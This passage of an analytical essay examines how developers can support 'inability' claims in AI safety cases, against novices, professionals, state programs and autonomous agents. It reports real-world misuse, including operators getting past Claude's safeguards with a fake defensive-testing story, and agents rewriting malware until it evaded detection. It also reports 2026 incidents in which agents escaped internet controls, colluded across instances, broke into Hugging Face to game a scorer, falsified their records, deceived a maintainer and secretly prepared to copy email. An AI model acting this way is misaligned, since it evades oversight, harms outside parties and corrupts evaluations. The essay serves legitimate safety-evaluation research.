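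The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark contest let people and agents play on the same teams. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, although agents held only 2.7% of registered accounts. Agents submitted 4.2% of the flags. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this doesn't prove that agents caused the stronger performance. The best teams may be the first to adopt new tools. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025, but the challenges had also changed.

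### One agent, alone and steered

Comparing an agent's runs with and without expert help, as described earlier, would answer much of this question. No published study from 2026 appears to make that comparison in full. RAND's randomised trial studied lower-skilled people, and OpenAI's experts had instructions not to steer GPT-6 Astra.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) recommends replacing human-assisted tests with fully autonomous ones, because mixing the two makes comparisons between systems unreliable. This is sensible for ranking agents, but a claim about a skilled group needs evidence from the human-assisted tests. Evaluators can avoid the mixing by reporting the two conditions separately. The survey also suggests giving partial credit for attacks that nearly succeed, which would help here by showing where an agent stopped and what an expert would have had to add.

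*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. The researchers ran a 24-hour hacking contest at a university with 17 new challenges, and gave the same challenges to four agents, each with three Claude models. The best combination, a company's own agent running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The researchers then asked the agent's developers to retry the five failures while watching the agent and intervening where they chose. The developers and agent solved two more together, which would have been enough for first place.

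In one of the two, the agent had to find the password to a program with a graphical window. The test environment had no display, so the agent spent its whole budget trying to make the program run. On the second attempt, a person experienced with such puzzles intervened three times. They told the agent to study the code without running it, gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and suggested a wider search of the code. The first and third interventions steered the agent. The second repaired the test environment, since any real attacker would already have had the list.

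Two rescues out of five is suggestive, but compatible with a true rescue rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The agent had already made up to three attempts at each challenge, and nobody gave it another without help, so some of the gain may be due to the extra attempt. The helpers had also built the agent, so they knew how it behaved better than most attackers would. The scores imply that the two rescued challenges were easy and medium, and that the hard one stayed unsolved.

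The bigger gap for an inability claim is that Tang and colleagues report expert steering only for the strongest combination of agent and model. The same agent with a weaker model, Haiku 3.5, solved 3 of the 17, and a developer is most likely to claim inability for a model like that. They say good software can't raise the limit set by the model's ability, but they didn't test whether an expert could.

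In the contest, 41 of the contestants joined the study and could use a chat assistant with the same Claude models. Most of the human teams in the contest did worse than the best agent alone. Users with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. An expert who reviewed some of the logs thought that strong players helped by stating hypotheses and passing on details the model couldn't see, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies. But even the experienced players usually ran whatever the assistant suggested, typically within half a minute, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. A developer therefore can't assume that professionals in a trial will steer the model well just because they have the skill to do so.

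In several studies outside hacking, the same model does much better with human help than without it. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent has to get lamps made in a simulated business and receives a written hint based on what another agent learned in a real-world attempt. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) gives an old model hints on hard workplace tasks. In *ProSoftArena*, a person takes over when the agent goes wrong.

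| Study | Model | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memphis* | Sol | 1.0 lamps per trial | 9.2 lamps per trial |
| *The Agent's First Day* | GPT-4o | Average score 0.24 | Average score 0.83 |
| *ProSoftArena*, mid-level tasks in a code editor | Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% success | 66.7% success |

These results support the suspicion that a model's failures alone are weak evidence of what it can do under good direction. In *ProSoftArena*, the weaker model gained the most, and it gained more on harder tasks. But the people who gave the hints in the first two studies already knew what worked, so they resemble the perfect helper described earlier. Experts who attack a real company have to find the answers themselves. The studies show how much steering could help a model, and a trial with real experts would measure how much of that gain they achieve.

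Human help is more useful to some agents than to others. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares full automation with an equal partnership between agent and human. It finds that the partnership turns some failures into successes, but that the benefit varies because the agent has to be able to understand and use what the person tells it. Agents in *ProSoftArena* rarely asked for help when they could, so an expert who waits for a request may contribute almost nothing. A trial should therefore let the experts interrupt.

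Biology has had only a few trials with experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates expert uplift trials as the most relevant evidence about risk, but finds that only Anthropic runs them and that there is no common standard. Leading models score about 52% on one virology test where experts score about 22%. Yet the uplift measured across the whole chain of work is low and uncertain, and it doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that uplift may have dipped once because the model recognised that it was in a trial and underperformed. A knowledge test therefore can't replace a trial with experts, and can't easily confirm the trial's result.

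### What a trial with professionals would take

A direct trial of the eight-step attack would be expensive. Evaluators would need about 67 attempts in each group to tell a 17% success rate from a 38% one, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 30 days per attempt, the experts without the model would work for about 2,000 days. At eight hours a day and $60 an hour, their time would cost nearly $1 million for a single kind of attack.

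A test that measures time can use far fewer participants. If professionals differ from one another in speed by a factor of two or three, fewer than ten in each group would probably be enough to detect a sixfold saving in time. This works only for tasks that most of them finish, which rules out a whole attack that succeeds one time in six. Evaluators could instead time single stages, such as finding a way in or turning a known flaw into a working attack, with and without the model. If each professional does some stages with the model and others without it, in random order, differences in skill largely cancel out.

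The professionals should be free to change the scaffold, bring their own tools and run several agents at once, since a skilled group would do all three. A third group of runs, with the agent alone, would add little cost and show whether the professionals help or hinder it.

The developer could then claim, for example, that professionals with the model achieve at most three times as many successes per year as professionals with the tools available on a stated date. Like a claim about novices, this should rest on the upper end of the estimate. It would also need the side-claim that time saved on separate stages adds up over a whole attack. If the experts in the example completed each stage six times as fast with the model, the claim would fail even if their success rate hadn't changed.

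## Can a developer claim inability against a state program?

The claim that a state program could not cause a given harm with a model is the hardest team claim to support, because evaluators cannot assemble the team. A developer can recruit novices for a laboratory trial and hire professional hackers by the hour, but it cannot hire another country's weapons scientists, and it knows little about what they have. In the form with blanks, A would be hundreds of specialists and R would be years of work. On RAND's scale of attackers, the strongest states can devote up to 1,000 people and $1 billion to a single cyber operation, compared with one person and $1,000 for an amateur.

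A state's money matters even if its people add nothing to what the model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. RAND's scale assigns a budget of up to $10 million to an ordinary operation by a capable state, enough for nearly 60,000 such runs. If a model succeeded at a harder task once in 10,000 independent runs, the state could expect about six successes, while an evaluator who did 12 runs would almost certainly see none. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a success, at a cost of about $5 million. This applies to work that a state can do in private, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws. On a live network, thousands of failed attempts would alert the defenders.

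### Data that evaluators don't have

A state may also have a private database of software flaws and fine-tune a model on it. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater. Evaluators also fine-tune models to check that they have brought out their full ability, but only on data they can get. Better examples can produce better performance, so a model that fails after the evaluators' fine-tuning might succeed after the state's.

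The state needs the model's weights to fine-tune it freely. An inability claim must assume the state has them, because the claim is about the model without safeguards, and keeping the weights secret is a safeguard. The assumption is realistic. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not judge that such states were making this a priority.

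Goemans and colleagues reply that developers can set their capability thresholds conservatively. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80% on some set of exercises, and the developer sets its threshold at 60%. A model just under the threshold is then safe as long as private data would add less than 20 points. In general, the claim holds if:

measured score + gain from private data < score at which danger begins

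Developers can estimate the gain from better scaffolds because they have watched scaffolds improve, but the 20 points are a guess because nobody outside the state has seen the gain from its private data.

A small rise in a model's average score can also accompany a large rise in its chance of completing an attack. The lopsided model in the eight-step example completes seven steps with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.02. Suppose a state has hundreds of worked examples of the weak step, and fine-tuning on them raises that probability to 0.8. The model's average across the eight steps would rise only from about 0.79 to 0.89, but its chance of completing the whole attack would rise 40-fold, from about 1% to 38%.

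A conservative threshold therefore works for models so weak that no plausible gain would make them dangerous. Closer to the frontier, a threshold with enough margin to account for a state's private data would probably classify every new model as dangerous. That might be the right decision, but the developer could then no longer claim inability.

Developers could at least measure part of the gain from training on private flaws. OpenAI now has a small private collection of previously unknown flaws that Astra found in real products. It could fine-tune a weaker model on half of the collection, test it on the other half, and then repeat the test after training on only a quarter to see how the gain grows with more data. It would still have to guess how much more data a state has.

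### Can a government do the testing?

Goemans and colleagues point out that states keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know which risk models to test. They suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which know things about state attackers that a developer doesn't. Such an agency could test the model using security flaws and methods it keeps secret, and tell the developer only the result.

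Zero Energy shows how far developers still are from testing inability claims against a state program. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range, but the experiment tested what the models could do without a state's help.

Testing with secret data would only narrow the gap, because a British agency knows what Britain has but can only estimate what China or Russia has. The agency would want to run the model on its own machines, since sharing a secret flaw with a company makes a leak more likely. Outside reviewers couldn't inspect the evidence, so that step of the safety case would rest on the agency's word. The agency may also want the model for its own operations, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about a worrying result.

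If the agency causes the specified harm in a test, the inability claim is false for any state with similar resources. But if it fails, the developer learns only that one well-equipped team didn't succeed in the time it had.

### How GTG-1002 divided the work

States already have skilled staff, secret software flaws and time. On the marginal reading, which counts only what the model adds, a developer might therefore be able to claim that its model gives a state very little. There is now evidence on this from real cyberattacks.

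In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

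The group built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, recorded the copies' findings, and moved the attack from one phase to the next. The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort.

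| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and set up the cover story |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | Scanned the target, then wrote and tested an attack (1 to 4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
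| Taking data from a database | Extracted the data and sorted it by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

In the two stages with times, the operators worked about one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes of Claude's.

A test of Claude alone would have missed what the operators contributed in those minutes. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. An evaluator who saw Claude report a false password might have marked the run as a failure, which would have been correct for Claude alone. But the same error delayed GTG-1002 only for as long as it took to check.

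Some of the operators' interventions are compatible with an autonomous test. Approving an attack gives the agent no information about how to carry it out, so evaluators could approve every request automatically. But telling the agent that a password is false gives it information about the task, so a success that depended on this shows only what a human-AI team can do.

Testing the operators alone would also have been misleading. They used mostly common open-source hacking tools and put their engineering effort into connecting those tools to Claude, so an assessment of their custom malware would have raised little concern. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate people could not have matched by hand.

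Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* recommends testing the model, its tools and the framework together. Irregular sells such tests, but its advice fits this case. A claim about a state program also has to account for the program's human operators. Evaluators could run the same framework with automatic approvals, with automatic approvals plus software that tries every reported password, and with trained operators. A developer can use automated tests for this kind of attacker if the setup with the password software does as well as the trained operators, but not if the operators do much better.

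### What did the model add for a state?

GTG-1002's decision to use Claude is some evidence that the model was worth using. Just Security notes that the group risked exposure by using Anthropic's agent. Its use of Claude could have been an experiment, as Russo thought LameHug was, but a group that expected no benefit from the model would have had little reason to let an American company see its operations.

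If people supply only 10 to 20% of the effort, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real increase is probably smaller, because the operators had to build the framework first and couldn't spend every hour they saved on a new target. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without Claude, so the gain in success per target is unknown.

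A Russian espionage group seems to have gained mainly speed from using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, which it links to the group that public reports call Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it evaded detection. The human operator mostly adjusted the instructions for these workflows. Anthropic found that the group had attacked or planned to attack more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

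A state already has programmers who can rewrite malware, so a test of whether its hackers could do this with a model would show no uplift. The model helps them do it faster, so defenders can no longer slow them down much by publishing a new detection. An evaluator would have to measure the time between a detection and the next working version of the malware, with and without the model.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can see only the use of its own models, so they don't show how much a typical state group gains. But they are strong evidence against a general claim that models add little to state hackers. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the misuse cases in its 2026 report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Anthropic's strongest class, so a developer can't assume that a state would ignore a model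 just because a stronger one exists.

Both campaigns were espionage. A state might gain less from AI in an attack meant to shut down a power grid, where the hard part may be handling the industrial equipment. A developer could still claim inability for that harm if it tested that step separately.

### How both findings about Mythos 5 can be true

For biological weapons, states more plausibly need little help, since a model supplies no laboratory and a state may already have the scientists. But Anthropic concludes in its Mythos 5 card that, without safeguards, the model would probably speed up well-resourced expert teams trying to develop a new biological weapon, and would make them meaningfully more likely to succeed. It also places Mythos 5 below CB-2, the threshold for models that can functionally substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop such a weapon.

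These two findings are about different comparisons. The invented figures below give a team's chance of developing such a weapon.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a world-leading specialist | 1% | 8% |
| Team with a world-leading specialist | 20% | 40% |

A team with only the model succeeds 8% of the time, compared with 20% for a team with only the specialist, so the model doesn't replace the specialist and would fall below CB-2. Yet it doubles the success rate of a team that already has a specialist, as a serious state program probably does. A model below CB-2 can therefore still give a large uplift to the attacker with the most resources.

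The threshold's wording also changed. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy as it applied to the earlier Mythos Preview, gives a version of CB-2 that covered a model able to "significantly help" attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Mythos 5 would have come much closer to meeting that version, but might still have fallen short because it also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

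Anthropic has evidence for both comparisons. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 can replace specialists came from an exercise in which six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence for rice against an engineered crop disease. Three biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams finished in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

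All six teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how much worse they would have done without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate. The speed would also matter less over a whole weapons program. Suppose a program takes 500 working days, including 72.5 days of planning. Cutting the planning to two days would shorten the program by about 14%, because cells and animals would still take as long to grow.

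Better choices may have a bigger effect. Outside experts found Mythos 5 strong at ranking candidate agents and combining knowledge from different fields, but weak at original ideas. They also found that it often carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. A novice might follow the flawed plan, but a state's scientists can supply the ideas and reject the plan. Their help would remove some of the failures that led Anthropic to judge the model below CB-2.

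Another trial supports the same conclusion. Five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They reported the most help with delivery and the least with acquiring and producing the agent, the steps where a state with its own laboratories probably needs the model least. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. But the teams were small, and Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes substantial expertise and often repeated attempts, and a state can supply both.

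Nobody could check whether the designs would work, because that would mean making them, so the evidence can't set an upper limit on what a state could achieve. Anthropic reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that, to its knowledge, Anthropic introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, so the decision may increasingly depend on trials with people.

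It is less clear whether states are using models for biological weapons. HLTH (2026) reports that when Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic had "reason for concern about well-resourced malicious actors" seeking such help. In September 2026, the company disclosed attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the disclosure before its release, calls the attempts examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. But WDBO, an American radio station, describes the actors as unnamed, so outsiders can't check his interpretation.

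Developers can avoid the problem by leaving states out of the claim. Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 5's uplift limited for attackers "who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons". This reasonable claim doesn't cover a state that already has the ability and wants to work faster. For Mythos 5, Anthropic can't claim inability against states on the marginal reading, because its own finding contradicts that claim. It has to rely on control arguments, namely that access is restricted and the weights are protected from theft.

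### Agents that match state-linked groups

If a model could run a whole campaign at the level of a state-linked group, the state's operators would matter less. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes AI systems that could run multi-stage cyber campaigns "without meaningful human direction", at a level comparable to top criminal or state-affiliated groups. At minimum, such a system could run an operation equivalent to the work of ten experienced hackers over several months with up to $1 million. It would also set up its own servers, evade detection, obtain money and computing power, and improve its own methods.

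Current systems don't clearly meet this standard. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without humans. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The Astra models' later success on Zero Energy weakens that finding, but the range had no defenders, and the median runs took hours or days, not months.

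If an agent met the standard on its own, some inability claims about teams would also be false. A criminal gang or small state that could start the agent would have the abilities of a state-linked group, whatever its own skills, so one successful autonomous test could refute the inability claims about all such teams. A failed test would be much weaker evidence that teams lack the ability, because a state might still supply a missing step, as GTG-1002's operators did by checking passwords.

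Even a successful test wouldn't show how much the strongest states could gain. They might supply undisclosed vulnerabilities or place an insider in the target organisation, and they could run many copies of an agent. A hundred agents that each matched ten hackers would nominally equal the 1,000 people in RAND's top category, but whether they worked as well as a real organisation of that size would depend on their coordination. To assess what these states could do, evaluators would still have to test agents together with people.

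States may also choose to help an agent less than they could. Ee and colleagues expect that operators who set up servers or restore a disabled agent would make an attack easier to trace, so a state has a reason to let the agent do this work even if people would do it better. An autonomous test would then better reflect what the state actually does, while a test with expert operators would show what it could do if it cared less about being caught.

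The agent's budget would also become harder to specify. In the form with blanks, the attacker provides R, but an agent that could steal money or break into cloud accounts could increase its own resources during the attack. A developer couldn't show inability by testing it only with the amount a state would be willing to spend. And if the operators lost control of the agent, as Ee and colleagues warn they might, a claim about a state and its model wouldn't cover what the agent did next.

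## When is the model alone the right thing to test?

An agent can do harm without an attacker steering it. It might escape its operators' control, or it might break into a company because that helps with a harmless task somebody gave it. Nobody wants the harm in either case, so nobody helps the agent cause it. The developer therefore needs an inability claim about the model acting alone.

Expert help would distort the evidence for a claim about the model alone. The lopsided model in the eight-step example completes the attack 38% of the time when an expert takes over its weak step, and about 1% of the time alone. If no expert will be there when the model goes wrong, 1% is the right figure, and a trial with the expert overstates the danger by a factor of about 40. Help can also hide dangerous behavior, because someone who watches an agent closely enough to advise it will probably also stop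 it from contacting strangers or attacking the wrong company. Those may be the actions the evaluators most need to see.

Testing the model alone still involves people. Evaluators have to tell the agent to attempt the harm, because an agent with no reason to attack would look harmless even if it were capable of the harm. This instruction gives the agent a goal it would arrive at by itself in the real case, and adds no skill. Evaluators can also play the people the agent tries to deceive, hire or persuade, as METR's overseer played the student in the phishing test. They should respond as strangers would, not as experts who hope the agent succeeds.

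### Inability and scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply inability arguments to scheming, which means an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They set aside misuse and treat the AI system as the main actor. They split the risk into three probabilities:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

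The product can't exceed its smallest factor. If a developer could show that the last factor was at most 0.1%, the limit Clymer and colleagues offer as an illustration, it would not need to know the other two. Invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% also multiply to 0.1%, but then the safety case depends on all three estimates, including the second, which is about what the model is inclined to do. Balesni and colleagues think the science behind this kind of estimate is too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on it.

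The inability arguments concern the first and last factors. Scheming inability means that the model can't do the reasoning scheming requires. To scheme, it would have to realise that somebody with opposing goals can affect whether it achieves its own, then play along for a while, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change the other party's goals. Harm inability means that a scheming model couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tried to prevent it. The relevant abilities include some that evaluators seldom test when they are concerned with human attackers, such as sabotaging the developer's own AI systems and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions.

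Even if a model is incapable of scheming, a malicious person could fine-tune it to plant flaws in software, and Balesni and colleagues want a full safety case to cover this risk.

Both arguments depend on the model doing its best in tests. Goemans and colleagues consider deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. That seems right, because a model that holds back for evaluators may well hold back for an attacker too, whereas a scheming model would hold back only until the test was over.

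The main remedy for deliberate underperformance is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible performance on very similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hold back on the rest. Experts can contribute a great deal to this, and the result is still evidence about the model alone, because they prepare the model before the run and don't steer it during the run. But their examples can also teach the model a worse method. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by simulation. If the examples show only exact derivations, the fine-tuned model may stop simulating and score below its real ability.

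A developer might also argue that a model can't do something because it lacks the necessary access. For example, a model with no internet connection can't attack anything on the internet. Balesni and colleagues warned in 2024 that such arguments get harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could gain access that its deployer never meant to give it.

### Research without researchers

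Several of the scenarios that Balesni and colleagues describe take place inside an AI company. A model that does AI research there might poison its successor's training data or misreport the results of safety research before the public had any access to the model.

Research without people could also move very fast. If researchers must do a tenth of the work themselves, even infinitely fast agents could make the research at most ten times faster. If the researchers' share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. If it falls to zero, people no longer limit the pace, though computing power and the length of experiments still do. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that if AI builds its successors faster than safety measures improve, the gap between what machines can do and what people can control could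 become increasingly dangerous.

The model alone is the right thing to test when the claim is about research without people. Even one step that agents can't do matters a great deal to such a claim, and an expert who does that step during a test hides the model's inability. In these tests, no person should choose the question, notice the dead ends or decide which results to believe. Anthropic found that people still make most decisions about what to do when they program with Claude, so human help with those decisions could make a large difference. Trials with researchers suit a threshold such as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which compares the model to a research assistant.

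A test for sabotage needs a researcher as the model's target. The model writes up an experiment with a false result, and a researcher who doesn't know about the deception reads the report as carefully as they normally would. If the researcher had coached the model on what reviewers overlook, a success would show only what the model could do with a dishonest insider's help.

### What happened in July 2026

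In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that safety cases might one day have to address AI systems acting autonomously, but called such capabilities "speculative at this stage". Their template put loss of control in a separate branch of the full safety case and did not develop it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, a United Nations scientific panel on AI now defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

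OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal hacking tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, but nobody told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

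Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. They were wrong about the scorer, so the break-in did not improve their scores. These figures are approximate because the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

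AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. However, most of the 19 actions came from one long sequence by one agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

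In that sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

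AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

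Autonomous threats are therefore no longer speculative in the sense Goemans and colleagues probably meant. OpenAI has since disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" and took months to discover or disclose them. Inc. Russia reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and no court has tested the figure of 80.

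None of this disproves a claim that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. The agents did far less damage at Hugging Face than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. In September, Amodei predicted that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but a developer that wants to claim inability now has to show why the forecast is wrong about its own model.

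### What the incidents reveal about autonomous tests

OpenAI's agents obtained internet access even though the company had disabled it, which is close to what Balesni and colleagues had warned about. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that in other incidents during 2026, configuration errors left a path to the internet open to models that had been told they were in a simulation. In an autonomous claim, R should therefore include whatever the model could obtain for itself from its starting position. Evaluators can estimate this by building a copy of the environment where the model will work and asking the model to get out.

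The Hugging Face incident also makes it less clear what "the model alone" is. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached separately, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An invented example shows how much sharing can add. Suppose an attack needs five discoveries, and each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. A single agent makes all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If 20 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still only about 1 in 5,000. But if the 20 share what they find, they will have all five discoveries about half the time:

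(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.52

A test of many copies of a model working together is still autonomous if no person helps them. If a developer runs thousands of copies at once, evidence from single agents doesn't support a claim about what its model can do without people.

Scores can mislead too. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have recorded failures on those tasks and missed that the same agents broke into a real company. Reading the transcripts is the usual way to catch this, but it isn't completely reliable, because the agents looked for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had succeeded in small ways.

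The maintainer's refusal in the AISI incident is weak evidence of inability. An inability claim leaves out the developer's safeguards, but it can count the target's defences, including a careful maintainer. However, AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and only narrowly. An agent that can approach many projects also needs only one of their maintainers to be less careful.

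### Able, but not inclined

An attacker who uses a model supplies the intention to do harm. Without an attacker, harm also depends on whether the model would cause it unprompted, which is the middle factor in Balesni and colleagues' formula. So even if a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to cause harm autonomously, it can still have a reason to think the model is safe, because the model may not be inclined to.

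After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. OpenAI reports that without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took the chance in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is much better at hacking, so a more skilled model can be less inclined to attack.

A clean result in such a test is good evidence that the behaviour isn't common, but weaker evidence against rare behaviour. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 opportunities. A thousand tests would have about a 10% chance of catching it, while a million opportunities in deployment would produce about a hundred incidents. A model might also behave well because it suspected it was being tested.

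A model's inclinations can also change unexpectedly. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

### Does one safety case need both claims?

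OpenAI said in its announcement of 1 September 2026 that safeguards for a model like Astra must cover two routes to severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised action without any malicious user. The second route exists during internal development as well as after release. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that harm may also come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research.

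OpenAI was writing about safeguards for a model it already considered dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a developer that argues its model is too weak to need safeguards, because it would have to show that neither people using the model nor the model acting by itself could cause the harm. So a safety case for a model that can be used in both ways needs a team claim and an autonomous claim.

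The autonomous claim and the team claim may need different assumptions about budget and access, even for the same harm. A lone novice has $1,000 and starts outside the target's network. An agent inside an AI company may start with access to valuable systems and a very large computing budget. OpenAI found that agents using unusually large amounts of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident. Which claim matters more also depends on the setting. When only a company's own staff can use a model, the autonomous claim matters more, though an insider or a thief could still misuse the model. For a chatbot that can't run commands, the team claim matters more.

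It may seem wasteful to argue for two claims when one test could settle both. The evaluators could give the model to the strongest possible team, with experts who are free to steer it or leave it alone. If even this team fails, then novices, criminal gangs and the model by itself should fail too:

P(H | M, R) ≤ P(H | strongest team, M, R)

This inequality holds only if the team could do everything the model might do alone. The team would need to start with the same access, run as many copies for as long, and let them continue whenever human interference would make them do worse. Professionals who attack a water company from outside meet none of these conditions when the concern is an agent that already works inside an AI laboratory. A sensible expert might also stop a group of agents well before 700 of them had joined an attack. And a test built around outside attackers would probably never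 cover sabotage of safety research.

A scheming model might underperform when working with experts as well as in automated tests. Experts may be better at noticing this, but if they did the missing work themselves, their success would hide the model's underperformance.

Testing a human-AI team is also uninformative when the team succeeds. This is likely for most cyberattacks, because the strongest team would often succeed without any model. The developer would still have to find out what the model could do alone.

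A single test of a strong human-AI team could be enough when the model is weak and no team can yet cause the harm, provided that some runs leave many copies of the model to work alone with the access they would have in practice. Those runs are effectively an autonomous test, so the developer would have somewhat less to organise but would still need to collect the same evidence.

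## What does each choice commit a safety case to?

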